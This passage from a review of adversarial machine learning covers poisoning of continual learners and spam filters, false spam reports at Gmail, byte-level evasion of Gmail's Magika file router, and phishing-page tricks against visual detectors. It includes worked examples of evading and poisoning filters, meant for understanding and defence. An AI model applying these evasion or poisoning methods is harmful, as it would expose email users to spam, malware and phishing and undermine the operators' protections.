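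The learner can't tell from a high score which of the two tasks caused it, so it discards both and restores the model it had before them. Each correct alarm may therefore discard an honest task along with the poisoned one. Hu and Duan prove that the excess risk shrinks at a rate of K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the length of the stream. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks can therefore quadruple the excess risk, and the stream must be four times as long to offset this. Tolerating fewer false alarms also weakens the guarantee, because a looser threshold lets more poison through. The full calculation stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a model with a million parameters, though an approximation cuts this to a few million.

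When bounded attacks that average zero are frequent, discarding tasks would leave nothing to learn from. The learner instead raises the penalty on the directions in parameter space where an attacker's budget would do the most harm. In the one-parameter model, raising the penalty H from 1 to 4 cuts the squared error left by a steady stream of these attacks to a third. But each task then closes only a fifth of the gap between the parameter and its true value, instead of half, so learning the same thing takes about three times as many tasks. Hu and Duan's penalty limits this slowdown to the vulnerable directions, and it gives a smaller bound on the error under attack than the standard penalty does. Earlier work used a similar bound to prove the standard penalty best when nobody is attacking, so a service that uses the new penalty when it isn't under attack probably learns somewhat more slowly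 than it could.

These results are for a model much simpler than an image classifier. The convergence proofs cover linear regression, in which every task shares the same true parameters and the attacker changes only the labels. Real tasks bring new classes, and the attacks above change pixels. The faster rate also assumes that the tasks' data line up in a convenient way and that the vulnerable directions stay the same over time. The negative results show that some streams defeat every penalty of this type, but they don't rule out other defences, such as checking against pictures the operator knows to be clean. "Frequent" describes how the number of attacks grows with the length of the stream, so an operator who finds 10 poisoned tasks in 100 can't tell which row of the table applies.

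Hu and Duan also tested the defences on image classifiers, in two tests of 100 tasks each. In the first, only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, which is close to the setting of the linear theory. In the second, a small network learned CIFAR-10 from scratch. With ten poisoned tasks at random positions, the check found all ten in both tests, and in the first test accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. iCaRL, a method that stores old images, coped better than plain EWC with these rare attacks. Under frequent attacks with perturbations that average zero, it did much worse than the methods that use a penalty, so stored images are a weaker defence against many poisoned tasks than Pawlak and colleagues' test with one poisoned task might suggest.

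## Email and phishing filters facing real attackers

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on their own models or in tests of live services. Email filters have faced attackers with money at stake for more than twenty years, and many filters learn from the mail they receive, including mail from spammers.

### How a spam filter learns from marked mail

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in messages that users marked as spam and in messages that they kept. It combines the counts using Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

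odds of spam = starting odds × (share of spam with word 1 / share of wanted mail with word 1) × (the same for word 2) × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. "Refund" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of wanted mail, a factor of 10, and "urgent" appears in 15% of spam and 3% of wanted mail, a factor of 5. A message with both words has odds of 50 to 1, or a 98% probability of being spam. The spammer then adds "agenda", which appears in 1% of spam and 5% of wanted mail, and "minutes", which appears in 1% of spam and 10% of wanted mail. Multiplying by 1/5 and 1/10 brings the odds back to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. A filter that blocks only messages above 90% lets the message through.

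Recipients then mark the message as spam, and the filter learns from their labels. Suppose it had trained on 1,000 spam messages, ten of them containing "agenda", and 1,000 wanted messages, 50 of them containing it. After users mark 100 copies of the new message, the word appears in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10%, compared with 5% of wanted mail. Adding "agenda" therefore no longer helps spam get through, but the filter also becomes slightly more suspicious of a colleague's email about an agenda.

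Some attackers may want to make a filter useless. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could do this to SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Rare words help explain why so few messages are enough. A word that appears in five of 1,000 wanted messages and one of 1,000 spam messages counts as evidence against spam by a factor of 5. If 20 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 21 of 1,020 spam messages and counts as evidence for spam by a factor of about 4. For a wanted email with four such words, the odds of being spam rise from 1:625 to about 290:1. One attack message can contain thousands of words, and its label is correct because it really is spam.

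Nelson and colleagues also found a targeted version of the attack that stops a victim from receiving particular emails. For example, a company could use it to keep a rival's bid out of a client's inbox if it could guess some of the words in the bid.

Getting spam past a filter by adding words can be difficult. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming added random words to a spam message and sent it to his own filter, POPFile, which let through only 0.04% of the copies. He did better when each message used a remote image to report whether it had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had found a small set of words that worked. This is a label-only attack, and mail programs can stop it by not loading remote images. A year later, Lowd and Meek found that retraining the filter defeated added-word attacks even when the new training mail contained attack messages. However, retraining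 on poisoned mail is how the attack studied by Nelson and colleagues gets a filter to block good mail.

### False reports at Gmail

Spammers can also supply wrong labels. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to try to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

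Bursztein recommends that the operator limit how much any user or small group contributes to the training data, compare each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and release the new one only if it handles a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly. If 1,000 accounts each report 100 spam messages as wanted, a limit of five reports per account cuts the false labels from 100,000 to 5,000. As with a stored face template, the attacker's share of the data the system learns from matters most. The attacker can respond by getting more accounts, and Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have created a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

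Criminals can also buy evasion services in the same market. Some services test a malicious file against all the common antivirus programs, and others disguise files until the programs miss them, with a guarantee. Criminals who use these services are running query attacks, although they need only a disguise that works and don't have to estimate a slope. Bursztein therefore advises operators to return as little feedback as possible, delay it, and combine several kinds of detection. Gmail's spam filter combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep network and other techniques.

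### The model that sorted Gmail's attachments

Adding components also adds places to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail checked attachments for malicious software. Running the most thorough scanner on every file would have taken too much computation, so Gmail first looked for known signatures and then identified the file's type, so that a scanner specialised in that type could examine it. One of the tools it used to identify the type was Magika, a small neural network that Google had published. An attacker who fools Magika keeps the file from reaching the right scanner, and so doesn't have to fool that scanner.

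The deployed version of Magika had the same weights as the public one, so the researchers, most of them at Google, could compute changes to files directly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however long the file is. Changing 13 of those bytes made it misidentify 90% of files in each of seven common formats, and the altered files remained valid.

The effect on the whole pipeline is less certain, and the study gives no success rate for it. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. This shows that an attack could get through, but they had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they also had to get around other file-type tools and rules based on file names. Some recipients' computers might not have opened the resulting file without help.

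The researchers then looked for a version of Magika that Google could keep private without losing accuracy. The table shows the share of files an attacker could cause Magika to misidentify.

| What the attacker faces | Bytes changed | Misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| The public model, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| The public model, keeping the file valid | 13 | 90% |
| A retrained private model, attacked through one surrogate | 10 | 35% |
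| The version that Google deployed, attacked with large resources | 50 | 20% |

Retraining alone helped little, because an attacker who trained many surrogates regained most of the original success rate. Training on altered files cut accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of 15. The deployed version instead scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network, using one round of a standard cipher, so an outsider can't predict how changing a byte will affect the network's input. This step adds less than a microsecond per file.

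Google has since put this defence into Gmail. It doesn't stop attackers who obtain the key and the weights, or who search for a weakness by sending very many files. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to stop the router from being the weakest part of the pipeline.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Google staff found that weakness, and no criminal is known to have used it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is typical, because criminals run a business and use the cheapest method that works, which is seldom computing a perturbation. The model is also only one part of the system. Facebook, for example, checks whether a script is making the post, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a spammer before running a classifier on the content. Blocked attackers can't tell which check caught them, and the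 check for scripts stops the rapid queries that many laboratory attacks need.

The main evidence comes from a security company's detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to compare a page's logo and layout with those of real companies. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174, which were sent to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The table shows the tactics used, with counts that add up to 147 because some pages combined several.

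| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks needs a gradient, and phishers have used some of them against text-reading software for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, a study of 451,000 real phishing sites, partly supports the finding. It lists removing the logo and imitating harmless logos among the main ways that phishers evade visual similarity detectors, but it also lists less crude methods that directly attack the models' processing steps.

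The 100 pages are a biased sample, however, because they come from the pages that left the detector unsure. A perturbation that worked well would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and the page would never reach the analysts. The sample therefore shows half-successful evasion and could miss the most successful kind. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient or guessed well. When they presented the work in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

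In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams fooled all seven with every page. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. One person needed 608 queries and finished by day 12. Another team sent 9,982, apparently from a script that took little human effort. Researchers compete to use fewer queries, but attacks that use few queries can take weeks of skilled work, which a criminal also has to consider.

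A phishing page that gets past the software must still fool a person, and the simple tactics can make that harder. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 470 people judged whether screenshots showed phishing pages. Pages drawn from the 100 were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also altered pages to get past a detector they had built. Pages with three of the four kinds of change fooled people as often as unaltered pages did, but added typing errors made pages easier to spot. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people would probably do worse in daily life.

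### Eight cases from the real world

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews well-known attacks that others had described as real or practical, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It leaves out attacks that needed no algorithm, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016.

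| Case | Who did it, and the result |
|---|---|
| Text copied from trusted software got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus | Outsiders, who told the company |
| A surrogate of Proofpoint's spam filter, built from data the filter left in emails | Outsiders, who told the company; other parts of the filter still worked |
| A face-recognition service exposed its code and training data | A configuration error; no known attack |
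| Stolen photographs, animated to pass a Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals, who took $77 million |
| Copying a translation service through queries | Academics |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics |
| A sound that defeats speaker recognition | Academics |
| Bing copying Google's search results | A competitor, according to Google; Microsoft denied it |

Only the tax fraud is a confirmed theft, and it was impersonation with fake video, which an in-person registration would have prevented. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't pay for a robust model. If an ordinary mistake and a successful attack cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

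loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of queries that are attacks

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its queries come from attackers, a defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 points. The random purifiers that Guo and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, so by this formula they would be worthwhile only if more than 11% of queries were attacks. The formula assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.13%, or one query in 800. Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models are built into other firms' products.

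Raff and colleagues' conclusion about poisoning is harder to accept. They rate it "unrealistic" for an attacker without inside access, and in the version published in 2025 they still report that they searched for such a case and found none. Yet Bursztein had described four attempts to poison Gmail's filter seven years earlier. Their rating is for an average company, and few companies run a filter that spammers have as much reason to corrupt as Gmail's. Even so, their search, based largely on one public list, missed a documented case at one of the largest email services in the world.

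### Incidents that nobody reports

The missed Gmail case supports the main reply to this argument, that victims seldom notice such attacks and seldom publish the ones they notice. A spam email that gets through because of a computed change looks the same as one that gets through by luck. A company that finds out has little reason to tell its customers or other attackers. The public knows about the false reports because a Google employee wrote about them, and about the 100 phishing pages because a security company opened its logs. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are little evidence about how many attacks go unreported.

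The reply weakens the evidence that criminals don't compute gradients, but it provides no evidence that they do so in secret. It also doesn't refute the economic argument that a criminal has no reason to pay for anything cleverer as long as a blurred logo or a bought disguise works. But Raff and colleagues expect computed attacks to eventually become the cheapest route if companies improve only their other defences.

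Gmail's router is the clearest case so far of a gradient attack being an attacker's easier option. Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to do harm, but they argue that here an attacker should have used them. Fooling a small network was easier than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner because the network's weights were public, the deployed copy was identical, and the file didn't have to look normal to a person. A phishing page does have to look normal, which may be why phishers still rely on cruder methods.

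By contrast, 2026 work on network intrusion detectors, which watch a company's traffic for break-ins, suggests that adversarial attacks on them are impractical. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that outsiders can't see such a detector's answers, which rules out attacks based on queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case, but it adds no new incidents and relies on earlier work led by Apruzzese for the claim that real intruders don't use gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regularly retraining a detector on recent traffic made gradient attacks less effective, even without altered examples in the training data. Retraining changes the detector before an attacker can use what they computed. At Gmail, however,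 spammers tried to exploit retraining with their false reports.
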